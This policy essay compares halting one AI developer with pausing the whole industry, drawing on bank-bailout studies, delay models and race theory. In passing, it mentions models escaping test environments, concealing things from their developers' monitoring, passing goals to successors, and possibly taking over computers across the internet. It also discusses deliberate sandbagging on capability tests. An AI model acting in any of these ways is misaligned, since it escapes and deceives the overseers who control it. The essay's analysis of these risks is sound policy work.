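There is little evidence of where Anthropic's customers went. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised businesses that had built Fable 5 into their software to find every tool that used it and switch to another model. They could stay with Anthropic by switching to Claude Opus 4.8. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* refers to paying customers "routed elsewhere" but gives no numbers. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few companies can have depended on it heavily. Halting a model that had been on the market for a year would probably have caused far more disruption.

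OpenAI could not take full advantage of the gap, because its new model reached the general public eight days after Fable 5 came back. Software developer Willison (2026) argued in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent* that competition from GPT-5.6 had forced Anthropic to abandon a plan to remove Fable 5 from its subscriptions, but two strong models on sale at once would have competed without any halt. The new safeguards may have driven away more of Anthropic's customers than the shutdown did. *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes users who complained that the returned model blocked basic biology questions and restricted their programming work.

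The halt also gave investors reason to worry, because Anthropic had filed confidentially to go public. During the ban, the forecaster FutureSearch estimated that the company would be worth about $627 billion after 90 days in a pessimistic case. That estimate rose to about $720 billion once the ban ended, while the middle estimate stayed near $1.1 trillion. These are one forecaster's estimates rather than market prices, but they suggest that the halt mainly increased the risk of a bad outcome.

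### Training continued

Lutnick's order restricted access to two finished models but did not require Anthropic to stop training others. Anthropic trained its new classifier during the halt, and its *Newsroom* lists the launch of another model, Claude Sonnet 5, beside the announcement of Fable 5's return. The order probably slowed some research, because foreign employees, unlike American ones, could not lawfully use the company's best models for two weeks. Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California complained to Reuters that the order stopped even Canadians and Britons at Anthropic from doing research and development.

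Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser and a critic of the order, speculated that people who fear AI could destroy humanity might welcome the order for slowing development (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). But Anthropic could keep building its next model, so they would have had little reason to welcome it.

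## Who gains and who loses under each kind of halt, and is that fair?

A government loan to one bank helps that bank against its rivals, while an order that halts one AI developer helps the developer's rivals. An official could therefore unfairly favor a bank by lending to it, and could unfairly favor an AI developer by halting its competitors or by doing nothing when the developer's own model caused an incident.

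The reversal changes who lobbies. A struggling bank asks for its own loan, and the public eventually learns who received it. No developer asks for its own halt, so any pressure would come from companies that the order does not name. If officials halt one of three leading developers, the other two divide its lost customers, so each has less reason to lobby than a bank that would get a whole loan. But a mistaken halt is harder to undo than a mistaken loan. The Fed's borrowers repaid their loans with interest, but nobody can give a developer back the months of training it lost.

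Fable 5 was unavailable for eighteen days, and there is little evidence from that period about where customers went. The 2008 rescue of American banks provides much better evidence of how selective government action changes competition.

### The nine banks of October 2008

The Treasury began its largest rescue program by trying not to single out any bank. Congress had just created the $700 billion Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP) to stabilize the financial system, and the Treasury decided to spend up to $250 billion of it on bank shares. The first $125 billion went to nine banks at once. *US Capital Purchase Program* (Lawson and Kulam, 2021) lists $25 billion each for Citigroup, JPMorgan and Wells Fargo, $15 billion for Bank of America, $10 billion each for Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Merrill Lynch, $3 billion for Bank of New York Mellon and $2 billion for State Street. Officials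 wanted the banks to accept as a group so that taking public money would carry no stigma and investors could not tell strong banks from weak ones.

The banks had little choice about taking government capital. According to CNNMoney's *Treasury pressed banks to take bailout* (2009), talking points prepared for Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson warned their chief executives that opting out was not "tenable" and that regulators would require them to take the money anyway. Strong banks therefore had to pay the government a 5 percent dividend and accept limits on executive pay, partly so that weak banks would not stand out.

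Including all nine banks in the program hid the weaker ones only briefly. Paulson had announced that "these are healthy institutions" (CBS News, 2009). But senior officials had serious concerns about some of them, according to an audit by the program's special inspector general, SIGTARP's *Emergency Capital Injections Provided to Support the Viability of Bank of America* (2009). Within about three months, Citigroup and Bank of America each needed another $20 billion. The inspector general advised officials to describe future programs of this kind more accurately, because their credibility depended on it.

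Officials have less reason to hide which company is in trouble in AI than in banking. When depositors learn which bank is weak, they may withdraw their money and cause the failure they feared. Telling customers that a model has escaped from its test environment does not make it more likely to escape again, and customers who run the model need to know. Publishing the details of a jailbreak could help attackers, but officials can withhold them and still name the company. Pausing every developer to spare one from embarrassment would stop several companies and leave customers worse informed.

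Any eligible bank could join the program on the same terms as the first nine, but some critics cited by Lawson and Kulam say that the government gave Citigroup and Bank of America much more leeway than smaller banks in how they left. The end of an industry-wide AI pause could raise a similar problem. If officials clear companies to resume one at a time, the first company cleared could gain a lead of weeks or months, even if the pause treated every company equally at the start.

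### Rescued banks and their rivals

Berger and Roman (2013) report in *Did TARP banks get competitive advantages?* that banks that received TARP money gained on those that did not. Among the 7,323 American banks they followed from 2005 to 2012, the recipients' share of their local markets rose by about 0.45 percentage points more after the program began than that of other banks. The average share was 4.9 percent, so this was a relative gain of about 9 percent.

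Recipients' profit margins grew too. The estimated effect would raise an average bank's gap between price and marginal cost from about 5 percent of the price to about 9 percent, mostly through lower costs. Berger and Roman think depositors and other lenders saw the recipients as safer and accepted lower interest rates. The gains were mainly or entirely among banks that repaid the government early, in 2009 or 2010, according to a summary by CFA Institute (2016).

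Stronger banks were more likely to get the money and might have grown faster anyway, so Berger and Roman compared recipients with similar banks outside the program. Recipients still gained market share, though in some of these comparisons only those that repaid early did. *Did TARP Distort Competition Among Sound Banks?* compared unsupported banks with better and worse prospects of a rescue. Those with better prospects charged more for loans and paid less for deposits, but their loans and deposits did not grow faster. The evidence that government backing raises margins is therefore stronger than the evidence that it draws customers from other banks.

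For a halted developer, the effect on reputation would be the opposite, because customers would take the halt as a sign that its product is unsafe or might disappear. A quick exit from the halt could help the developer, as early repayment seems to have helped some banks. If government testers cleared it within weeks, it could advertise the result, while its competitors would have no such certificate. The size of the effect on banks is a poor guide to the size for AI developers, because banks sell similar products in thousands of local markets, whereas AI customers choose among a few models by what they can do and cannot use a halted one.

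Government backing for some banks can also make their competitors more reckless. Gropp, Hakenes and Schnabel (2010), in *Competition, Risk-Shifting, and Public Bail-out Policies*, studied more than 5,000 banks in 30 countries, using 2003 data. For each bank, they used credit ratings to estimate the market share of competitors that a government would probably rescue. Where that share was 10 percentage points higher, problem loans were higher by 0.56 percent of the bank's assets, compared with an average of 2.82 percent. The difference fell to about 0.42 percent of assets when they allowed for different types of bank. The protected banks took no extra risk unless the state owned them.

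Gropp and colleagues argue that protected banks can borrow cheaply and so offer better prices. This reduces their competitors' profits, and a company with less to lose takes bigger risks. The data cover only one year, and countries with many protected banks may differ in other ways. But they got a similar result from a second method that traced the effect through competition.

By this reasoning, a halted developer is like the unprotected bank. Its competitors take its profits during the halt, so it returns with less to lose and more reason to cut corners. The competitors now have more to lose and should become more careful, though the chance to overtake a halted leader might matter more to them.

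The power to halt a single developer could distort competition before anyone used it, by giving some developers something like a bailout guarantee. If the military depended heavily on one company's models, customers might conclude that officials would never halt that company. Customers who needed uninterrupted service would then prefer it, even if its models were no better or safer.

### Political connections and general programs

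A program that is open to everyone can still favor particular companies. Duchin and Sosyura (2011), in *The Politics of Government Investment*, examined applications by publicly traded firms to the same bank program, which eventually invested $204.9 billion in 707 institutions. Of the 537 eligible firms whose application status they could determine, about 80 percent had applied. They excluded the banks that received the largest initial investments from their tests, because officials had chosen those banks for their importance to the financial system.

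Regulators were 9.1 percentage points more likely to approve a firm if one of its directors had worked at a banking regulator or the Treasury, after allowing for the firm's size and financial health. They were 6.3 points more likely to approve a firm headquartered in the district of a House member on a key finance committee. They were also more likely to approve firms that spent more on lobbying and campaign contributions.

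After the program, quarterly stock returns for the most connected 25% of recipients fell by 1.4 percentage points relative to the least connected 25%, although the two groups had performed similarly before it. This is evidence against the innocent explanation that connections helped by giving officials better information about which banks were sound, because the connected recipients should then have done well. Duchin and Sosyura also tested connections that should not have mattered, such as donations to candidates who lost, and found that these had little effect.

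This evidence applies fairly directly to AI halts because it concerns how officials use discretion rather than what they hand out. A well-connected developer would presumably find it easier to avoid an order or to persuade officials to investigate a rival. It would have a similar advantage under an industry-wide pause if officials could grant waivers, since each request would resemble a bank's application.

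But nobody could run the same study on AI developers, because the pattern among banks appeared only across hundreds of decisions. SIGTARP's *Opportunities to Strengthen Controls* examined applications that had drawn outside inquiries and identified just one institution that had received more discretion than others, and even that approval was lawful. With three leading developers and perhaps one halt every few years, reviewers would have only the individual files, where favoritism is hard to see. It therefore matters more for AI than for banks that officials publish their criteria before they need them.

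### Who gains from an industry-wide pause?

An industry-wide pause can protect the leader or let others catch up, depending on what it forbids. The table shows a six-month halt in a hypothetical industry where the second company is two months behind the leader and a newcomer is six months behind. In this example, every company advances at the same speed unless halted, and a halted company makes no progress.

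| | The leader | The second company | The newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order against the leader alone | Falls four months behind the second company | Takes a four-month lead | Draws level with the old leader |
| Pause on all improvement | Keeps its two-month lead | Stays two months behind | Stays six months behind |
| Ban on going beyond the leader's current level | Loses its lead | Draws level after two months, then stops | Draws level at the end |

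Under a pause on all improvement, the leader could charge customers for having the best model for six extra months. Without the pause, the second company would have matched that model in two months.

Market shares would still shift somewhat, because companies could compete on price and service. If they had to move all their computing power from training to serving customers, the supply of AI services would rise. A company that had used half its chips to serve customers could now serve about twice as many people. Prices might fall, which would help customers but hurt developers with weaker models, who rely mainly on low prices to attract buyers.

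Newcomers would suffer most because they may have nothing finished to sell. A start-up with $300 million that spends $30 million a month can last ten months without revenue. If it kept spending at that rate through a six-month pause, it would have four months left to finish its first product, while its established competitors would have earned money throughout. It could cut its spending, but mainly by dismissing researchers it would need later. Its unfinished model may also be no more dangerous than those already on sale, in which case stopping it would make nobody safer.

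Established companies might therefore support a pause for the wrong reasons. IFP warns that a new system of regulation could be misused, for example by concentrating power in a small set of companies. A ban on going beyond the leader's current level carries less of this risk, since newcomers could continue until they reached that level. But several companies would then have models as dangerous as the one that prompted the pause.

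A pause on all improvement also treats careful companies badly. A developer that spent three extra months testing its new model might still be testing when the pause began, while a careless competitor had already released its own. The careful company would have to keep offering an older product. Companies that saw a pause coming would have a reason to cut testing short and release their models before it began. Officials could reduce this problem by allowing companies to complete and release models whose training had already ended, provided the models passed an independent safety test.

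The two kinds of halt also affect staff differently. If officials stopped one company from training new models, its researchers could leave for a rival that was still training them. Under an industry-wide pause, no American frontier developer could offer them that work, though a foreign one might.

### Is it fair to stop one company, or all of them?

One argument against firm-specific orders is that officials should treat two companies the same way unless there is a relevant difference between them. By that principle, if the reason for a halt is the danger that a model presents, and a rival has an equally dangerous model, it is unfair to halt one company and spare the other.

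The premise that a rival's model is equally dangerous is often the hardest to establish, because officials usually know much more about a model that has caused an incident than about its competitors. Even if the premise is true, the argument supports halting every developer with an equally dangerous model, which may not be the whole industry. An industry-wide pause wrongly treats companies with harmless models the same as those with dangerous ones.

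A defender of firm-specific orders might argue that a company cannot escape an order by pointing to competitors that were spared, just as a speeding driver cannot escape a fine because others got away. That is a good answer to a company that claims it did nothing to justify the order, but not to one that complains the government targets only companies it dislikes.

The argument from responsibility favors firm-specific orders, because it is fair to make a company bear the costs of its own choices. Developers choose how to train, test and contain their models, and an incident results from those choices, so the developer responsible should bear the cost of the halt.

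Incidents also depend on luck, which weakens the claim that they result from choices. Suppose three equally careless developers each have an independent 10 percent chance of a serious incident in a given year. The chance that at least one has an incident is about 27 percent, and the chance that exactly one does is about 24 percent. In roughly nine out of ten years with an incident, only one company would have one, and it would look uniquely careless although the other two had behaved in the same way. To be fair, an order based on responsibility would have to compare the company's precautions with those of its rivals.

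Opponents of industry-wide pauses argue that nobody should be punished for another's accident, so a pause after one developer's incident is unfair to companies that had no part in it but suffer heavy losses. This argument depends on whether a pause counts as punishment. Governments quarantine people who have been exposed to a disease to prevent harm, without accusing them of anything. Similarly, if one developer's incident reveals a fault that its rivals' models probably share, stopping those models is a precaution. If the fault came from one company's badly configured test environment, the others have a much stronger complaint.

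Treating a halt as a precaution also weakens the argument for firm-specific orders. If the purpose is to prevent harm, it hardly matters who was to blame. A developer should stop if its model is dangerous, even if it did nothing wrong, and should be allowed to continue once it has fully repaired the model, even if it was careless. Blame matters more in deciding who pays. A government could stop several companies and require the one whose negligence caused the incident to compensate the others, though their lost profits might be too large for it to pay and too uncertain to calculate.

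Fairness also requires protecting companies from officials who dislike them. Some officials will misuse their powers to hurt opponents or help friends. An order that names one company lets them do so without harming anyone they want to protect. A general rule would burden their friends too, so companies are safer under general rules. The study of bank applications supports the premise that connections influence officials. The Pentagon had been in conflict with Anthropic for months before the order against the company, which explains why people would suspect a misuse of power but does not prove one.

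### Can a general rule punish one company?

The AI Futures Project makes a strong version of this last argument, claiming that a government could not use a limit on computing power to punish one company. The group admits that a company could bribe officials to ignore violations, but it expects bribery to be easier to catch than a biased risk assessment.

A rule can single out one company without naming it, because whoever sets the threshold can choose whom it covers. Suppose the largest training runs at three developers used 9, 6 and 5 times 10²⁶ calculations. A halt on developers that have exceeded 7 times 10²⁶ would apply only to the first.

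However, a simple threshold can single out only the top company. An official who disliked the second company could target it alone only by adding another condition, such as a revenue limit or a cutoff date, or by choosing a measure on which that company came first. Each added condition would make the real target easier to recognize.

One safeguard is to set the threshold relative to the leader, so that a rule covers every developer whose largest training run used at least half as much computing power as the largest in the industry. In the example, the threshold would be 4.5 times 10²⁶ and the rule would bind all three companies. It would bind the leader alone only if the leader's largest run used more than twice as much computing power as any rival's. Officials would still have to verify the figures, and a company with a more efficient training method could build a dangerous model below the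 threshold.

A rule that covers every developer can still hurt one much more than the others. The AI Futures Project proposes that developers use at least 70 percent of their computing power to serve outside customers. This would hardly affect a company that already used 65 percent that way, but one that used 30 percent would have to more than double its share, and one with no customers would have to find some quickly or leave most of its chips idle. The proposed nine-month minimum age for models used in AI research would also affect developers unevenly. A developer whose best model is ten months old could keep using it for research, while one that finished its best model last month would have to return to an older one.

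With so few developers, officials would know these facts and could choose the rule that did the most damage to a company they disliked. A uniform rule still offers some protection. It makes punishing one company harder, since it usually hurts others too and gives them a reason to object. It also leaves fewer decisions to individual officials once it is in force. But it cannot make abuse impossible, as the AI Futures Project suggests.

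### Which rule encourages companies to hide incidents?

Officials learn about many incidents only if someone tells them. The AI Futures Project recommends that companies share details of safety incidents but expects few to do so unilaterally, because it is not in their competitive interest. Many companies have started giving some of this information to METR, which evaluates AI models. IFP wants Congress to pass laws on incident reporting and whistleblower protection.

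Firm-specific orders give a developer the strongest reason to conceal its own incidents. If it reports one, it may have to stop while its rivals continue, whereas if it stays silent, it will be halted, and perhaps fined, only if someone finds out. When a report is certain to lead to a halt, a company that cares only about money will report if the halt costs no more than the chance of discovery multiplied by the combined cost of the halt and the fine. With a 25 percent chance of discovery, the fine must be at least three times the cost of the halt, or $3 billion for a halt that costs $1 billion. Raising the chance of discovery to 50 percent would reduce the necessary fine to $1 billion, so inspectors and whistleblowers may achieve more than very large penalties.

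An industry-wide pause would usually cost the reporting company less than a halt on it alone, because its rivals could not take its customers or overtake it. If the pause cost it $600 million instead of $1 billion, a fine of $1.8 billion would be enough to deter it from hiding the incident, given a 25 percent chance of discovery. A leading company might even want to report a minor incident, since a pause on all improvement would preserve its lead.

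Although firm-specific orders discourage developers from reporting faults in their own models, an industry-wide pause would discourage them from reporting faults in each other's. Under firm-specific orders, a company that discovers a fault in a rival's model gains by telling the government, and may be tempted to exaggerate. If the same report would stop its own training too, it has a reason to keep quiet. Amazon's warning about Fable 5 fits neither case neatly, because Amazon was both an investor in Anthropic and a competitor.

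The developer usually knows about an incident first and understands it best, so more is lost when it stays silent than when an outsider does. An outsider may notice a jailbreak in a public model, but probably won't notice that an unreleased model has concealed something from its developer's monitoring system.

If an industry-wide pause were triggered by capability rather than by an incident, much of the penalty for reporting incidents would disappear, but companies would have a reason to manipulate capability tests. The AI Futures Project warns that developers might deliberately make their models perform badly on these tests. It thinks auditors could probably detect this, for example by giving a model extra training on the tested tasks to see what it can do.

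A power to halt a single company would do less to discourage reporting if a report did not automatically lead to a full halt. The law could give a company that reported promptly a short period to fix the fault under supervision, and reserve a full halt for dangers that the company could not or would not fix. It could also impose a longer halt on a company that had concealed an incident. Officials would still have to halt an honest company whose model remained dangerous, so companies would have some reason to stay silent.

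## How long does each kind of halt delay the most capable AI?

Halting one leading developer holds back the most capable AI only until the next developer catches up, which in 2026 would probably take one to a few months. Pausing every American developer could hold it back for longer, because the nearest developers outside the pause are mostly in China and further behind. Both estimates come from a simple model, and several of its assumptions are doubtful.

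### The smaller of two numbers

Suppose an official halts every developer ahead of a certain company for H months, and that company, which remains free to work, is L months behind the leader. At first nobody improves on the leader's best model. If the halt ends before L months have passed, the leader resumes where it stopped and reaches each later level of capability H months late. If the halt lasts longer, the free company catches up after L months and continues advancing, so the delay stops growing. The halt therefore delays the frontier, the highest capability any developer has reached, by the smaller of H and L.

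Once a halt on the leading company lasts longer than the runner-up's lag behind it, each further month sets that company back another month but does not delay the frontier any further. An order against any other company never delays the frontier, because the leader keeps working.

### How far apart the developers are

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests of AI models, gives one way to estimate how far one developer lags behind another. The best score has been rising by about 15 points a year. At that rate, a developer 2 points behind the leader, for example, would be about 1.6 months behind. When the gap is this small, a modest error in either company's score could double the estimated lag or reverse the companies' order.

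The lag also shrinks if progress speeds up. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report. If the whole industry's index scores rose twice as fast, a 2-point gap would equal a lag of only 0.8 months. But IFP notes that Epoch's tests showed no recent acceleration as of August. In the same Associated Press report, Amodei estimates more loosely that American developers are usually at most a few months apart and seldom lead Chinese models by more than six to 12 months.

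Estimates of China's lag depend on how much Chinese developers can copy from American companies. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead in raw capability at about 4 to 8 months. Chinese developers owe much of their progress to methods that American companies discovered and to distillation, the training of a model on the outputs of a better one. If American companies stopped, they would produce nothing new to copy, and the group thinks China would then need about a year to catch up. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* similarly estimates that China is 6 to 7 months behind now and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American work so closely.

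Other estimates are less precise or less optimistic. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* puts the lag at several months or more. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants a worldwide halt, thought an American pause might delay the most capable AI by only around six months (*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, 2025). They expected a joint American and Chinese halt to last a couple of years before some other country caught up.

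The table applies the model to these estimates.

| Who stops | Lag of the next free developer | Delay from a 6-month halt | Delay from a 12-month halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leader alone | 1.6 months (a 2-point gap) | 1.6 months | 1.6 months |
| All American developers, low estimate | 4 months | 4 months | 4 months |
| All American developers, high estimate | 8 months | 6 months | 8 months |
| All American developers, if China has nothing new to copy | About 12 months | 6 months | About 12 months |
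| American and Chinese developers | About 24 months | 6 months | 12 months |

On these figures, a six-month American pause delays the frontier two and a half to four times as long as a six-month order against the leader. The last row may overstate the delay. David Bellamy, describing his own employer's work, says his UAE-backed institute is only about six months behind the American leaders. If he is right, a year-long halt would have to cover the United Arab Emirates too.

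### Rivals that speed up or slow down

The simple model assumes that the free developer advances at the leader's usual speed. If it instead starts g months behind and advances at v times that speed, a halt of H months delays the frontier by g + (1 − v) × H months, up to a maximum of H. When v is 1, the result is the same as in the simple model.

An order against one company is likely to raise v for its rivals, which may gain its researchers, its customers and the computing power it would have used. If a rival 1.6 months behind became 10 percent faster, a six-month halt would delay the frontier by 1.0 month and a twelve-month halt by only 0.4. A sixteen-month halt would cause no delay, and a longer one would make the most capable AI arrive sooner than if there had been no halt. The 10 percent is invented, but when the starting gap is this short, even a small increase in the rival's speed can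 noticeably reduce the delay.

A national pause would probably lower v for Chinese developers. If they are six months behind and would need twelve months to catch up, their speed is about half the usual American speed. An eighteen-month pause would then delay the frontier by 6 + 0.5 × 18 = 15 months, although China would be ahead for the last six months of the pause. In practice, Chinese developers might slow down later than this, because they could still copy American models already on sale until they caught up, though copying could not take them further.

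ChinaTalk compares this to professional cycling, where a rider just behind the leader faces less wind and saves energy. Besides distilling the leader's models, followers can use efficiency gains that others have already proved, buy specialized training data more cheaply, and pick up ideas from blog posts, spies or conversations at parties. American rivals presumably also get some of these benefits, so halting the leader might slow them slightly. Amodei accepts part of this argument in his November essay, writing that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

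### Halts that leave work going

A ban on releasing models does not delay the most capable AI if companies can keep training, as Anthropic did during the Commerce Department's order in June. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk, responding to Amodei's first essay, predicted the same result for the whole industry. He thought research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new abilities from the public.

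A release ban can still affect the race with China. If American companies held back each model for an extra six months, Chinese developers would have to wait six months longer to learn from it. ChinaTalk concludes that this would probably preserve the true American lead and might widen it. That is a good result for a government worried about what customers will do with a model.

Limits on computing power also cause less delay than their size suggests. Each step up in capability takes a multiple of the computing power needed for the last, so a company that gave up half its chips would lose much less than half its progress.

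Some of the delay may disappear after a halt ends. Companies could spend a pause generating training data, finding more efficient methods and installing new chips, and then advance faster than before. If they advanced at one and a half times their usual speed for the first four months, they would recover two months, so a six-month pause would delay the most capable AI by only four. The AI Futures Project worries most about this after a long international halt, when computing power left unused for years could produce very sudden progress. It worries less about a national pause, which could hardly last long enough for as much unused computing power to build up.

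### What race theory predicts about safety

The length of a delay does not show who will reach the next level or how careful they will be. If the halted leader was the safest developer, a less careful company might get there 1.6 months later. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model of how competition affects precautions, which can help show when halting a leader makes the remaining race more dangerous.

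In their model, n teams compete to build the first true AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ (mu), and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI then succeeds with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

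Suppose none of the n teams knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety s by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and each extra win is worth s × e to it, where e is enmity. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and the cut makes those wins slightly more dangerous. The gain and loss balance when s = μ/(e × n), so more teams or more enmity mean less safety. If μ is at least e × n, every team chooses complete safety.

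The table gives the chance of disaster when e is 1 and μ is 2, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| What the teams know | Two teams | Three teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 33% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 50% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 53% | 67% |

Information makes the race more dangerous in these examples, because a team that knows a rival is close has a reason to reduce safety. When everyone's capability is public, the winner's safety depends only on its lead over the second team. The winner can keep its safety level as high as that lead divided by e, because the second team could then win only by taking so much risk that it would rather lose.

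Halting the leader of three developers can raise or lower the chance of disaster, depending on the gaps between their capabilities. The finding that two teams are safer than three compares races between randomly chosen teams, so it does not apply when an official singles out the leader. Suppose three teams have capabilities of 1.6, 1.2 and 1.1, and e is 1. The leader is 0.4 ahead, so the chance of disaster is 60 percent. Halting the leader leaves a new leader who is only 0.1 ahead, and the chance rises to 90 percent. If the capabilities were 1.6, 1.5 and 0.9, halting the leader would instead cut the chance from 90 percent to 40 percent.

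In this version of the model, removing the leader changes nothing on average, because the gap between second and third place is as likely to be large as the gap between first and second. Pausing all the teams would also change nothing, because it would preserve every gap. The model does not include time, so it cannot represent the main benefit supporters expect from a pause, which is more time to make AI safer.

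It also makes the equally strong assumptions that there is one winner, that only the winner's precautions matter, and that each added bit of safety slows a developer by the same amount. Real developers release one model after another and learn from each other's successes and accidents. Amodei disputes the link between safety and losing. He argues that good practices attract researchers and that rivals then copy those practices to compete for staff, which he calls a "Race to the Top". His evidence is mostly his own experience of recruiting, and he concedes that commercial pressure in the other direction is very real.

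The finding about information is also open to doubt. The AI Futures Project suggests that if every company trusted the same outside risk assessments, each could slow down a little after seeing the others do so. Racing teams in the 2013 model choose only once, so they can't do this. The group admits the arrangement would be fragile, because one defector could restart the race.

The basic claim that close races make developers less careful has held up better than the details. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, argues that if Chinese companies were level with American ones or just behind, companies would release models with fewer safety checks and governments would hesitate to regulate. By the same reasoning, an order that turned a comfortable lead into a tie between two American rivals could make both less careful.

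### The companies' own pauses

Developers paused some of their own work in 2026, which gives a rough test of whether rivals slow down when one company does. OpenAI paused model training after the Hugging Face breach. In November, Anthropic postponed pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how well its behavior matches what its developers intend. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that it would continue if progress by January was too slow.

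If Anthropic was the leader by 1.6 months, the simple model predicts that its six-week delay held back the frontier by the same six weeks, or about 1.4 months. If it was not the leader, the model predicts no delay to the frontier. The true effect is probably smaller than 1.4 months, because Anthropic continued its smaller research projects. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports Amodei's view that this would make up for some of the lost time, but far from all of it. The company also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, which may slow it for longer than the six weeks.

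Anthropic is also trying out a rule against using any new frontier model for research on more capable successors during the 14 days after training, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Researchers may still use the model for safety and security work during that time.

Competitors showed no sign of slowing their releases in response. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), and OpenAI released new versions of its own models in late November. These releases are weak evidence about training, because the companies had trained the models before Amodei announced the delay. If competitors postponed their next training runs, the effect would appear in 2027.

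On the day of Amodei's announcement, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed a limit on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Companies would have to prove they had reliable safeguards before moving to each new level. The Chinese edition of the UA.News article, *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, adds that OpenAI researchers want common rules for the whole industry, because otherwise careful companies will lose to reckless ones.

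An earlier delay suggests that this fear is reasonable. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June, and Amodei later wrote that the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a skeptical commentary. If rivals had waited too, Anthropic would have kept its lead. The estimate is Anthropic's own, and nobody outside the company can check it.

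Tech Trenches makes a similar complaint about the November delay, that outsiders never saw the original schedule and will not see when training begins. It accepts that Anthropic postponed something, because the prospectus for the company's share sale mentioned a delay of more than a month in October, and a false statement there would have carried legal risk. The prospectus also warned investors that safety measures could slow Anthropic's progress relative to competitors.

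Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which requires stronger safeguards as models become more capable, reflects the same worry. In February 2026 the company dropped its promise to pause whenever those safeguards were inadequate, and it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The reasoning follows from the delay model, in which a company that stops alone when L is close to zero gives up its position and gains the world almost no time. Nine months after the change, Anthropic nevertheless postponed its training run while rivals were close behind.

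### Who could supply an extra year?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the September essay that began this debate, Amodei (2026) aims for much more time than any single company could provide. He writes that "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used it to improve alignment. He argues that today's models are worth studying for this purpose, whereas those of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behavior.

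By the estimates above, halting the leader would provide about a tenth of even the shorter period. An American pause might barely provide a year, if China depends on copying as heavily as the AI Futures Project believes. Two years would require China to stop as well, and perhaps other countries. Amodei does not call for a halt. Steady slowing might use the same lead more gradually, but it could not gain more time than the amount by which developers outside the arrangement lag behind.

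Amodei's plan has three steps. Each company would first give outside evaluators access similar to that of its employees, which Anthropic promised to do on its own. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) points out that Anthropic can take only the first step alone, and that letting others watch is different from slowing down. Companies would need the government to exempt them from antitrust law before they could reach their agreement, and Amodei considers an international speed limit on AI that improves itself "just at the edge of the possible", in Infobae's Spanish version.

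The "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July had already called for an international effort. The AI Daily Brief reports that Amodei signed it, along with chief scientists and co-founders of leading companies. Critics called the signatories naive about China and accused them of asking Washington to stop work that their own companies could stop. The second criticism is fair for any risk that comes from one company's work. It is weaker for the general speed of progress, which one company would hardly change by stopping alone.

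IFP examined the letter's argument and found reasonable evidence that companies are close to automating much of AI research. It found less evidence about how much this would speed up progress or how dangerous it would be. The case for seeking a year's delay is therefore less certain than the calculation of whose halt could produce it.

### When stopping one company is enough

Delay is the purpose of a halt in all these calculations, but sometimes an official only wants to stop a particular model from doing harm. If a model escapes because its developer built a faulty test environment, repairing the environment removes that danger. A rival that overtakes the developer a few weeks later does no damage if it does not share the fault. In that case, an industry-wide pause would delay useful AI for months to fix a problem at one developer.

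The AI Futures Project, which generally favors broad rules, accepts much of this. If a company catches a model trying to pass its own goals to its successor, slowing down would probably help, but withdrawing that model until the company has a good remedy is more important. An order against one company can require this, regardless of the size of L.

Amodei argues that the Hugging Face breach was not such a case. He reports similar but less severe incidents across the industry, including at Anthropic, and says every frontier company should act as though the breach had happened to it. This is more credible because he implicates his own company when he could have blamed a competitor. He expects that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of AI agents with the same faults could take over computers across the internet. If that forecast is right, the 1.6-month delay from halting OpenAI would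 have added little time to prepare.

An order that halts one firm therefore works best when the danger is a fault in that firm's model, and worst when the danger is what the model is capable of doing. Officials will often have to act before they know which danger they face, so the law also needs tests for when to extend a halt to other firms.

### Would a national pause help China?

The usual objection to an American pause is that China would use it to take the lead. Amodei said in a 2025 interview with ChinaTalk that this argument was "absolutely correct". He proposed building a large lead and using part of it for safety, so that a country two years ahead might take six months to make its AI safer. Anthropic's *2028* argues that a lead of 12 to 24 months is possible if the government stops Chinese companies from smuggling American chips, renting them abroad and distilling American models.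 In the delay model, these measures raise L, which allows a longer pause. They would also protect Anthropic from competitors, which is a reason to check its estimates against other sources.

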